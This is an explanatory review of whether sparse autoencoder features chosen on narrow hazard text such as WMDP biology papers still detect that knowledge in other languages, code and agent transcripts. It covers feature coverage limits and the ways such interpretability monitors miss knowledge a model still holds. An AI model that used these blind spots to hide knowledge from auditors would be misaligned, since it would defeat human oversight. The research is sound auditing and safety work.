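# Do features learned from a narrow hazard corpus detect the same knowledge in other kinds of text?

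## Feature dictionaries, hazard corpora and what counts as off-distribution

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to read the internal state of a large language model. It breaks that state into thousands or millions of features, many of which follow a recognisable subject, such as a bridge, a disease or a type of programming error. Researchers also call the trained SAE a dictionary, because its features form a fixed vocabulary for describing the model's state. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by looking inside it.

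Feature dictionaries could help auditors detect dangerous knowledge in a model. A model can refuse a question while still holding the answer, so an auditor who reads only the replies may miss what a differently worded request would bring out. A feature that tracks knowledge about biological weapons would give the auditor evidence beyond the replies. Some researchers have therefore trained dictionaries on text about one dangerous subject, or used such text to choose which features to monitor. That text consists largely of research papers and exam-style questions, but a deployed model also has to process slang, Korean, Python and long automated jobs. A feature found using the narrower text may not respond to the same knowledge in those other forms, and it is unclear what an auditor can conclude when the feature does not activate.

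### How a dictionary rebuilds an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that later layers modify. These vectors are called activations. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a public set of dictionaries for the Qwen family of models. In the models it covers, each vector has between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers.

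Single numbers in an activation vector rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses. The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The second is that it can represent more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If both hold, an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and the task is to find that list.

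A dictionary does this with an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix and adds a bias, which yields one raw score per feature, and there are many more features than numbers in $x$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. A feature fires on a token if its value is still above zero after that step. The decoder multiplies each surviving value by that feature's direction (a column of $W_{dec}$) and adds up the results, and the sum $\hat{x}$ is an attempted copy of $x$. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make this loss small:

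$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. $S$ penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and using fewer features. Templeton and colleagues use an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the feature values, and a $\sigma$ that only sets negative scores to zero. McDougall and colleagues penalise the number of active features, and their $\sigma$ (called JumpReLU) leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature and otherwise sets it to zero. A TopK dictionary keeps the K highest scores on each token and drops the rest.

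In a toy example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder and decoder both use these directions, all biases are zero, and every feature has a threshold of 4.5. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus 0.1 for each active feature. A token with activation (3, 4) produces scores of 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so only the third feature is active. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activation exactly, and the loss is 0.1. Without thresholds, all three features would be active, the decoder would return (6, 8), and the loss would be 25.3.

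A token with activation (3, 2) has scores of 3, 2 and 3.4. No feature fires, so the copy is (0, 0) and the loss is 13. The activation still extends 3.4 units along the diagonal direction. That the diagonal feature did not fire shows only that its score was below 4.5.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Those in *Qwen-Scope* have roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features, with 50 or 100 active on each token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which has about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Reconstructions from their dictionaries account for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the features can miss up to 35% of it.

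The training loss has no term for meaning, so researchers work out what a feature responds to after training, mostly by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. Their label is a guess about how the feature will behave on text they have not read.

### Probes and AUROC

A linear probe is the older way to read a concept from a model's activations. Researchers collect texts, label each one as containing the concept or not, run the model over them and fit a linear classifier, typically logistic regression, to the activations. Each probe covers one concept, whereas a feature dictionary is trained without labels specifying which concepts its features should cover.

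A sparse probe combines a feature dictionary with a linear classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) builds one by passing labelled activations through a dictionary, computing each feature's average value on the positive and on the negative texts, keeping the k features whose averages differ most, and fitting logistic regression to those alone. The study mostly sets k to 16 or 128. With k = 1, the classifier uses a single feature, which is closest to an auditor monitoring one dictionary feature.

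Such studies usually report AUROC (also written AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two hazardous texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, which makes it good for comparing methods. It is a little awkward for single features because they are exactly zero on most texts, and ties count as half. A feature that fires on a quarter of the positive texts and no negative ones therefore has an AUROC of only 0.625, even though it never fires wrongly. Its sensitivity, the share of positive texts on which it fires, is 25%, which is often the more useful figure for an audit.

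### WMDP, the public hazard corpus

A hazard corpus is a body of text about one dangerous subject. The standard public example comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) built mainly for research on unlearning. Unlearning tries to remove a subject from a trained model without damaging the rest of what the model learned.

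WMDP consists of a test and a group of document collections. The test has four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A version of the paper gives the total as 4,157, while Scale Labs gives 3,668 for the public set. The biology collections are a "forget" corpus of papers from PubMed, the index of biomedical research, which were used as material for the questions, and a "retain" corpus of papers from across general biology. Li and colleagues kept the forget papers out of the retain corpus and also screened it with a list of hazard keywords. The Center for AI Safety's download page, the *WMDP Benchmark* collection, lists about 24,500 entries in the biology forget corpus. Unlearning researchers still use the biology forget corpus. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses WMDP's papers as the text to forget and a Wikipedia-based corpus as the text to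 keep.

The benchmark deliberately excludes the most dangerous material. Its questions cover knowledge that precedes, borders on or is a component of truly hazardous knowledge, and domain experts removed whatever they considered sensitive. That included 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private check. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones when measuring what a model can answer. The result doesn't extend to features, because a feature that fires reliably on the public papers could still miss the material the experts removed.

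The two parts also differ in form. A journal article and a quiz question may contain the same fact but share little else, so if a feature is chosen using the questions, testing it on the papers is already a test on a different kind of text.

### Training the dictionary and choosing its features

Researchers train the feature dictionary on one body of text, then identify which of its many features matter for the hazard. For the second step they normally use another, labelled set of text and keep the features whose activity differs most between dangerous and harmless examples. Both steps are fitted to data, and the data for either one can be narrow while the data for the other is broad.

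The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries are among the most general in their training data. McDougall and colleagues trained them on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, then adapted copies for the chat models with public collections of user prompts and Gemma's replies. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries only on medical text, using 195,000 question-and-answer items, or around 50 million tokens. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, combined the two approaches by fine-tuning a general dictionary on 13.9 million tokens of web text that a search method had selected as closest to a small sample of physics papers.

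The training text limits which features a dictionary can learn. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) write in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that a feature must appear in the training activations for the dictionary to learn it, and that repeating the same activations cannot supply a feature that was absent. Researchers use the labelled set only to select among the features the dictionary has already learned. A poor selection is easier to fix than a missing feature. If researchers used English exam questions and selected a feature that responds only to English, the dictionary may already contain a better one, which they could find with a new labelled set and no retraining.

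*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a small project built over a hackathon weekend, uses both a general dictionary and dictionaries trained on WMDP text. For the model Gemma 2 2B, DeLeeuw took an existing general dictionary and selected features by comparing their activity on prompts from higher and lower hazard tiers. The evaluation set held only 75 prompts, 22 of them in the tier nearest to real hazard. DeLeeuw trained one of the WMDP dictionaries, for Gemma 4, on about 5,000 documents from the *retain* corpus plus 22 prompts, so its narrow subject is ordinary biology and it is hardly a hazard dictionary. DeLeeuw states that it has not been validated as a hazard detector. Because "trained on WMDP" can refer to quite different parts of WMDP, a reader has to check which part was used.

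Many published tests of generalisation change only the labelled text, because good general dictionaries are free to download and training new ones is expensive. In a typical study, Kantamneni and colleagues used existing dictionaries unchanged, fitted sparse probes on eight tasks, and then tested the probes on altered examples. Three tasks changed language, three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two used harder versions of standard grammar and inference tests. Their results therefore apply to features selected from a general dictionary with a narrow labelled set. They do not show how a dictionary trained on hazard papers would perform under the same changes.

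Fewer studies test a dictionary on text unlike its training data. Muhamed and colleagues evaluated their physics dictionary on research papers and on physics instructions written for chat models, to see whether it had learned the template of the text instead of the concepts. Koriagin and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on mathematical text and Python code, but scored each on held-out text from its own domain, so those scores don't measure the effect of either kind of shift.

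A text can therefore be off-distribution relative to the dictionary's training data, the examples used to choose features, or both. A French paragraph is off-distribution for features chosen with English examples, but it may not be for the dictionary that contains them if the training data included plenty of French. It would be off-distribution for both if the dictionary had been trained only on English journal articles.

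### Four shifts

Rewording is the mildest change because it alters only the phrasing, not the language or subject, but it can still matter. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) lists cases from TopK dictionaries, where a feature fires only if it ranks among the K strongest. In one case, changing somebody's favourite colour to their most cherished colour in a news fragment dropped a feature from 128th to 205th.

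Translation replaces nearly every token but leaves the meaning roughly intact. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "living room" that had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French test prompts. Templeton and colleagues, however, report a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that fired strongly on descriptions of the bridge in several languages. From two hand-examined features in different models, we can tell that both outcomes occur but not how often.

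Code may contain the knowledge without its usual vocabulary, since a script can carry out a procedure even if none of its variable names refer to it. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to code with security flaws and to prose about such flaws, as an auditor would hope. They also found a feature that fires on errors in Python, C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose.

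In agent work, the knowledge also appears in a different setting. An agent is a model that carries out a long task with tools, and the relevant knowledge may take up only a few lines among plans, file listings and program output. DeLeeuw cites ABC-Bench, a biosecurity benchmark that scores whole tasks and includes code for laboratory robots. A transcript from such a task mixes code, long context and unfamiliar phrasing, and any of these could be why a feature doesn't activate on it.

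All four comparisons assume that both texts contain the same knowledge. A loose paraphrase can drop the important detail, and a program may implement only part of what a paper describes. Templeton and colleagues describe a related difficulty. They say they did not measure sensitivity properly because it is hard to generate text about a concept without biasing the sample.

### Three questions about a silent feature

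When a feature does not fire on a text that carries its concept, the model may still represent the knowledge. There are three separate questions: whether the model represents the knowledge, whether the dictionary has a feature for it, and whether that feature fires on this text.

Researchers can check what a model represents without a feature dictionary, by questioning the model or fitting a linear probe. Li and colleagues did both after unlearning. Their probe, trained on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, did only slightly better than chance on the other half, which they read as a sign that the knowledge was gone and not just hidden. But when they applied the same unlearning method to a related model and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity retain corpus, its performance recovered. A successful probe is good evidence that information is present, but information may still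 be present when a linear classifier fails to find it. The check also has to use the kind of text in question, because a model that handles a subject well in English may represent it poorly in a language it has rarely processed, in which case no feature could be expected to fire.

A dictionary can lack features for things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They add that the lack of a dedicated feature does not mean the information is missing from the reconstruction. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City, but someone searching for a "New York City" feature would not find one.

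The "living room" feature is an example of the remaining kind of failure. It exists and its label is accurate for English, but it does not fire on the French phrase. Even within a single language, a feature can fail to fire because its score is just under the threshold or because a more specific feature has taken over part of its role. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against equating an inactive feature with absent information. They list at least four other possible reasons that a search for a feature may fail: the part of the model under study, the constraints built into the dictionary, the dictionary's training data, and the encoder's errors in turning an activation into features.

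## How the training text decides which concepts get a feature

A dictionary has a fixed number of features, and a large language model appears to represent many more concepts than any dictionary built so far can hold, so training has to leave some out. Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. This is a problem for anyone looking for hazardous knowledge, because ordinary text contains very little of it.

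### Why frequent concepts come first

The training loss is an average over tokens, so a concept counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the expected loss as a sum over concepts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which concept $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of features the dictionary has for it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss it causes when present. $N$ is the size of the dictionary. In the simplest case, a concept without a feature adds 1 to the loss each time it appears, and a concept with a feature adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. Giving concept $i$ a feature then lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$.

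If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a feature for a concept found on one token in a thousand lowers the loss by 0.0009. A feature for a concept found on one token in a billion lowers it by a millionth as much. The loss is lowest when the $N$ most frequent concepts each get one feature and the rest get none, regardless of how dangerous any concept is.

The derivation assumes that each feature serves a single concept and that different concepts lie at right angles. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries break both assumptions, so the cut-off will be less clean in practice. The basic effect is still easy to find. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search for a purple-underparts feature in an image model's dictionary trained on bird photographs. None of the four images retrieved for the best match showed purple underparts.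 Too few birds in the collection had them for the dictionary to learn a separate feature.

A concept without its own feature may also be mixed into other features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained dictionaries of only 4,096 features on those activations. They argue that when a dictionary is much too small, minimising the squared error encourages features that blend several true directions. Their best dictionaries reached an F1 score of about 0.88 (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases caught, and 1 is perfect). Linear probes on the same kind of data averaged 0.97, although only for the 4,096 most frequent directions. Even the rarest direction appeared in about one sample in 2,000, so the test is easy compared with finding a concept that appears once in millions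 of tokens.

### How rare is too rare

The best measurements on a large language model come from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. To find out whether a concept had a feature, Templeton and colleagues ran a prompt naming the concept, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A human then judged whether any explanation picked out the concept. A feature with a poor explanation would count as missing, so the figure of about 60% for London boroughs in the largest dictionary is an estimate of the share with a feature that a careful searcher would find.

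They then compared whether a concept had a feature with how often its name appeared in a sample resembling the training text. They used 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency cut-off for having a feature was similar in all four categories.

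A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so the cut-off for an even chance was around one mention per 12 million tokens. The other 65% of its features never fired in the sample. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live features to have one for a concept mentioned once per billion tokens.

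That would take an enormous amount of computing. They expect the amount of training data to grow in proportion to the number of features learned, and compute grows with the product of the two. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would multiply both the features and the training data by about 83, so compute would rise roughly 7,000-fold if the share of dead features stayed the same. The count of dead features can also be wrong, because a working feature for a concept that appears once per billion tokens would have about a 99% chance of not activating in a ten-million-token sample, and would then be recorded as dead.

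The comparison is confounded because the text used to train the dictionaries was very similar to the text used to train Claude, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which of the two frequencies mattered. If only the frequency in Claude's training data mattered, training the dictionary on different text would not change which concepts get a feature.

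### The arithmetic of choosing the text

If the dictionary's text does matter, the potential gain is very large. Take a dictionary trained on 400 million tokens, a common size for a small research project. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens is expected 0.4 times in that text:

$$4 \times 10^8 \times 10^{-9} = 0.4$$

Koriagin and colleagues give the probability that a concept is missing from the training set as $(1-p)^U$, where $p$ is the concept's frequency and $U$ is the number of different activations in the set. Here that probability is about 67%. In most of the remaining cases the concept would appear exactly once, which is very little data for learning both a direction and a threshold.

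Now suppose that the researchers choose text in which the concept occurs once per 10,000 tokens. The same training budget contains it 40,000 times:

$$4 \times 10^8 \times 10^{-4} = 40{,}000$$

The concept also ranks higher by frequency. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet held for a dictionary with about 33,000 live features, a concept would need to occur about once per 33,000 tokens to get a feature, and this one would now be well above that rate.

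The formula treats tokens as independent draws, but Koriagin and colleagues caution that real activations are correlated. An article about an obscure subject will mention it many times, so an average of 0.4 occurrences could mean that most samples of text contain nothing on the subject while a few contain a whole article. The chance of a complete miss would then be above 67%.

Training on more text provides more examples of a rare concept, but it doesn't make the concept more common relative to others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a GPT-4o dictionary with 2.1 million features, trained on 136 billion tokens. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 136 times in that much text. By the same rule, though, the cut-off for a dictionary of that size would be around one occurrence per two million tokens, so the concept would be nearly 500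 times too rare. The features would go to more common concepts instead. Choosing text in which the concept is more common raises both its count and its frequency rank, so it helps with both constraints.

### Adding bioweapons text to the mix

In a short note in *Circuits Updates* (September 2024), Anthropic researchers reported finding few features specific to biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the 34-million-feature dictionary. The most relevant features covered dangerous and illegal goods in general, which was broader than the researchers wanted.

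Anthropic then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training mixture. The feature that best predicted harmful biology prompts now covered a specific topic within the subject, and another important feature covered a second one. Anthropic presented this as a possible answer to the "feature coverage" problem. Learning every feature in a layer might take more computing power than training the language model did, but developers can steer a smaller dictionary towards the subjects they care about.

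The result also helps with the confound, because the dictionary's training text changed while Claude's stayed the same. Claude must already have represented these narrower topics in some form, but the original dictionary had no feature that isolated them.

The note is fairly thin evidence. Anthropic asked readers to treat the updates like preliminary experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting. The note gives two example features but not the number that appeared, and it does not separate the effect of the added text from ordinary variation between training runs. That variation can be considerable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features in one dictionary recurred when they changed just the random starting point. Anthropic's team later built bioweapons classifiers from dictionary features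 and found that the added text improved them, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the new features.

### Web text against chat text

Researchers made a more controlled comparison for a different safety-related concept, refusal, in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a chat model with about half a billion parameters. Earlier work had linked chat models' refusal of harmful requests to a "refusal direction" in activation space. The researchers computed this direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions by averaging the activations at the end of the harmful ones and subtracting the average for the harmless ones. The direction gave them a target, known in advance, that a good dictionary ought to contain. Most dictionary studies lack such a target.

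The researchers trained two dictionaries on the model's middle layer, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of training text. One used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. They kept all other settings identical and even wrapped the web text in the model's chat format. They then tested both dictionaries on both kinds of text.

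| Training text | Test text | Active features per token | Variance explained | Prediction quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

The last column shows how well the model predicts the next token when the dictionary's copy replaces the real activation. A score of 100% means no damage, and 0% means the damage is as great as when the activation is replaced with zeros. Each dictionary did best on the kind of text it had learned from. On the other kind, explained variance fell by about five percentage points for the web dictionary and seven for the chat dictionary, even though both used more active features. The scores come from only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens per test, so the small differences in the last column are weak evidence.

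By these averages, the web dictionary looks usable on chat text and only slightly worse than the chat dictionary, but it was far worse at representing the refusal direction. The researchers ranked each dictionary's features by how much their average activity differed between harmful and harmless instructions, then fitted a weighted sum of the top features to the direction. It took more than 32 features from the web dictionary to match the direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did. An average over all tokens can hide this gap because refusals account for so few of them.

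The top features also differed. Of the three highest-ranked chat features, two fired at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless ones. The top web features included one that often fired at the end of the assistant's replies and one that fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. The researchers suspected that the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions, so a dictionary of this size has room only for the broader concept. That fits the frequency argument, although they did not count the harmful instructions.

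Two further comparisons point to the text as the cause. A dictionary trained on only the users' side of the conversations, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web dictionary, which was trained on four times as much data. The researchers trained two more dictionaries on the base version of Qwen, before its chat training. The one trained on chat text recovered the chat model's refusal direction better than the dictionary trained on the chat model with web text. For this concept, the training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the chat model itself.

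This is better evidence than the bioweapons note because the dictionaries had the same size, budget and settings, and the researchers chose the target beforehand. But it comes from one small model with one dictionary per dataset, so the random starting point could explain part of any difference. The dictionaries also used the older L1 design, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold for the TopK or JumpReLU designs that are now more common. They suggested, but did not test, that a much wider dictionary trained on web text might find the refusal feature without any chat text.

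### Whether larger dictionaries solve the problem

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results on the benefits of larger dictionaries. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on Llama-3.1 8B and varied the number of different activations used for each, repeating activations to keep the total amount of training fixed. At the largest budget, 1.28 billion presentations, a dictionary with about 16,000 features needed 20 million different activations to come within half a percentage point of its best explained variance, while one with about 128,000 features needed 160 million. The larger dictionary's best explained variance was also higher, at 72% compared with 65%.

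Larger dictionaries reconstruct more, but they need more varied text. Koriagin and colleagues recommend finding the smallest set of activations that reaches the plateau and repeating it, which saves a lot of storage. This is sensible for average reconstruction on web text but could be a poor choice for rare hazards. For a dictionary of about 32,000 features, the plateau began at 40 million activations. A concept that occurs once per billion activations has only about a 4% chance of appearing in a set that size, and its absence would barely change the explained variance. An auditor who wants such a concept in the dictionary would have to add examples of it to the stored set deliberately.

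Good scores also do not determine which features the dictionary contains. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that good measured performance does not guarantee that a dictionary's features are reproducible.

Extra features may also go to concepts that already have some. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* describes earlier evidence that when a dictionary is enlarged, some of the new features capture new information while others refine what the smaller dictionary already had. Michaud and colleagues studied an extreme form of this. Some concepts may occupy what they call a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space instead of a single direction, such as a circle for a cyclic concept. On a toy circle, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of features, because each could cover a smaller arc. If the circle represents a very common concept,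 covering it more finely can lower the loss more than adding a first feature for a rare concept would.

Their model has two exponents. Concept frequencies fall with rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a single concept falls with the number of features assigned to it as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

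With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large would cover about five times as many concepts. The shortfall was larger in a simulation with only one manifold, placed at the top of the frequency ranking. There, a dictionary with 100 million features covered just 3 million concepts, because nearly all the other features were used on the manifold.

Real dictionaries probably don't behave this badly. Michaud and colleagues found that loss declined slowly as features were added on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. When they let that distance vary, as it would if a concept could be present more or less strongly, the gains stopped after about two features per dimension. They consider this the more realistic case. They also checked public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and did not find large groups of features pointing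 in almost the same direction, which heavy crowding on a manifold should produce. They leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the concepts in a language model.

The benefit of a larger dictionary also depends on which layer of the model it is trained on. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 public dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Reconstruction error fell with dictionary size at different rates in different layers, and the geometry of the activations predicted these differences better than depth alone did. The study did not measure which concepts had features, but its results are a reason for caution about the one-over-live-features rule, which Templeton and colleagues derived from a single layer of a single model.

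The training method, as well as frequency, affects which rare features are learned. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares methods on synthetic data where the true features are known. Techniques for reviving dead features improved recovery even among the rarest features, and the paper's own method recovered even more of these. The comparisons used a single random seed, and the methods had different target sparsities. If the gains carry over to language models, better training could lower the frequency cut-off somewhat.

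### A new feature can be as narrow as its text

Researchers can get a feature for a rare concept by choosing the training text, but the loss measures that feature only on the text they chose. If every added document is English prose, a feature that fires only on English prose lowers the loss exactly as much as one that would also fire on Korean or Python, so training does not favor the broader feature.

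The experiments on bioweapons and refusals did not test whether features carry over to other kinds of text. Anthropic measured how well the new features predicted harmful biology prompts, but did not report separate results for translated text or code. The Qwen researchers measured refusal on instructions in a chat format, and the dictionary that did better had been trained on text in that same format. A feature might still carry over if the model uses one direction for a concept in every language and format. A dictionary trained only on English could then learn a direction that also detects the concept in Korean, if the Korean activations are strong enough to pass the feature's threshold.

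## What fitting a dictionary to one domain gains and costs

Training only on text about one domain is the simplest way to make its rare concepts common in the training data. The dictionary then uses all its features for that domain and, by most of the usual measures, describes it much better than a general dictionary does. But researchers have mostly measured this on text that resembles the training text. Narrow dictionaries have often done worse on other text, even text about the same subject.

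### Medical exam questions

O'Neill and colleagues argue that researchers should train a separate dictionary for each domain instead of one for everything. Of the roughly 195,000 medical items in their training text, 183,000 came from one set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and only 450 came from a collection that includes research abstracts. They joined each item's question, options, answer and any explanation into one string, using the same layout throughout, so that the dictionary would need few features for text structure.

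They trained medical JumpReLU dictionaries with between about 16,000 and one million features on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google's general dictionaries for the same models. The medical dictionaries explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance in the activations at every level of sparsity. The model also predicted the next token better when it used the medical dictionaries' reconstructions of its activations than when it used Gemma Scope's. Some of this gain may come from the exam layout, because its recurring tokens count toward the average.

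To test whether the features were meaningful, GPT-4o-mini explained each one from passages on which it fired. A language model then used the explanation to guess whether the feature would fire on other passages. The published examples include medical features for infectious mononucleosis (F1 of 1.00), femur injuries (1.00) and taste sensations (0.94). The examples from Gemma Scope, the general dictionary, include features for the word "often" (0.98), forms of "get" (0.99) and the articles "a" and "an" (0.94). The explanations predicted firing well for both sets, but the general features mostly fired on common words.

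Some of the medical features may also respond to particular words. One is labelled "lapse", and its examples are a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. Both examples for the mononucleosis feature contain the word "mononucleosis", so its perfect score doesn't show whether the feature would fire on a description of the disease that doesn't name it. The scoring also skipped any feature with fewer than 250 recorded examples, which would exclude the rarest concepts.

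O'Neill and colleagues then fitted a linear map to predict the dictionaries' error on each activation, $x - \hat{x}$, from the activation $x$. If the map predicts the error well, the dictionary has probably missed concepts that the model represents as directions. The medical dictionaries' errors were less predictable than Gemma Scope's. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires.

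That claim goes further than the measurements support. When they added the map's prediction to each dictionary's copy, the share of variance still unexplained was higher for the medical dictionaries. For example, suppose a medical dictionary misses 20% of the variance and the map recovers a fifth of that, leaving 16%. A general dictionary might miss 35% but have three fifths of it recovered, leaving 14%. The medical dictionary has the smaller error overall but the larger error after the linear correction, and nobody knows what that remaining error contains.

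The study did not test the dictionaries on text outside this question collection, such as clinical notes, textbooks or general text, and it describes no held-out portion of the collection. The interpretability scoring covered 49 million tokens from the same pool of about 50 million that supplied the training text, so nearly all the scored passages had probably appeared in training. The paper mentions human and steering evaluations but gives no results for either. The study is good evidence that a narrow dictionary fits its own domain better, but it does not test whether the mononucleosis feature would fire on a doctor's letter.

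### The cost on general text

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* measures both the gains and the losses from fitting a dictionary to one domain. The researchers took a general dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned a separate copy on a billion tokens from each of three domains, and scored each copy on its own domain and on general web text. They also tried leaving the general dictionary unchanged, training a second dictionary of 1,024 features to predict its errors on the domain, and adding the two outputs together. The table gives the variance explained.

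| Domain | Original, on the domain | Fine-tuned, on the domain | With add-on, on the domain | Fine-tuned, on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 83.7% | 71.6% | 44.8% |
| Russian text | 45.5% | 82.9% | 72.5% | 51.7% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 85.0% | 77.4% | 51.5% |

The original dictionary explained 71.9% of the variance on general text, and fine-tuning on chemistry lowered that by 27 percentage points. The drop was much smaller in the Qwen comparison of web and chat text, at five to seven points, presumably because both datasets cover many subjects.

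The chemistry dictionary also averaged 95 active features per token on general text, up from 50. Together these features described the text less well, so many of the firings probably had little to do with the features' labels. The researchers set the thresholds using each dictionary's training text, which may have made them too low for other text. An auditor who uses a narrow dictionary on text unlike its training text should therefore expect false alarms as well as misses, although the paper reports only averages, not the behaviour of individual features.

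The add-on avoided nearly all of this loss, keeping the score on general text within 0.2 points of the original. But add-ons need a lot of training text. Those trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, and the entire medical question collection has only half that many tokens. Add-ons also gain less on the domain itself. The post *domain specific saes*, which compares the options on school and college subjects, also finds that fine-tuning a general dictionary or training a new one recovers slightly more of the model's prediction loss than an add-on does.

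An auditor looking for hazardous knowledge may not mind if the dictionary describes cookery or sport badly. How well it describes the same hazardous knowledge in other kinds of text matters more.

### The physics test

Muhamed and colleagues tested this with their physics dictionaries. They had started from a general dictionary for the model Gemma 2B, trained on a large collection of web pages called OpenWebText. They then fine-tuned it on OpenWebText passages that resembled a small sample (9,200 tokens) of physics papers from the preprint site arXiv. Because both stages used OpenWebText, the method mostly changed the share of physics in the training text.

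They compared several ways of choosing the text. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval converts the seed and each document into an embedding, a vector that summarises a text's meaning, and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the seed's. A third method reranks the results of either search by estimating how much training on each document would reduce the dictionary's loss on the seed.

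The first test set had 4.8 million tokens from other arXiv physics papers, and the second had 700,000 tokens of physics instructions written for chat models. They ran the model on each dictionary's copies and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. They compared dictionaries at similar numbers of active features and averaged the results over three training runs.

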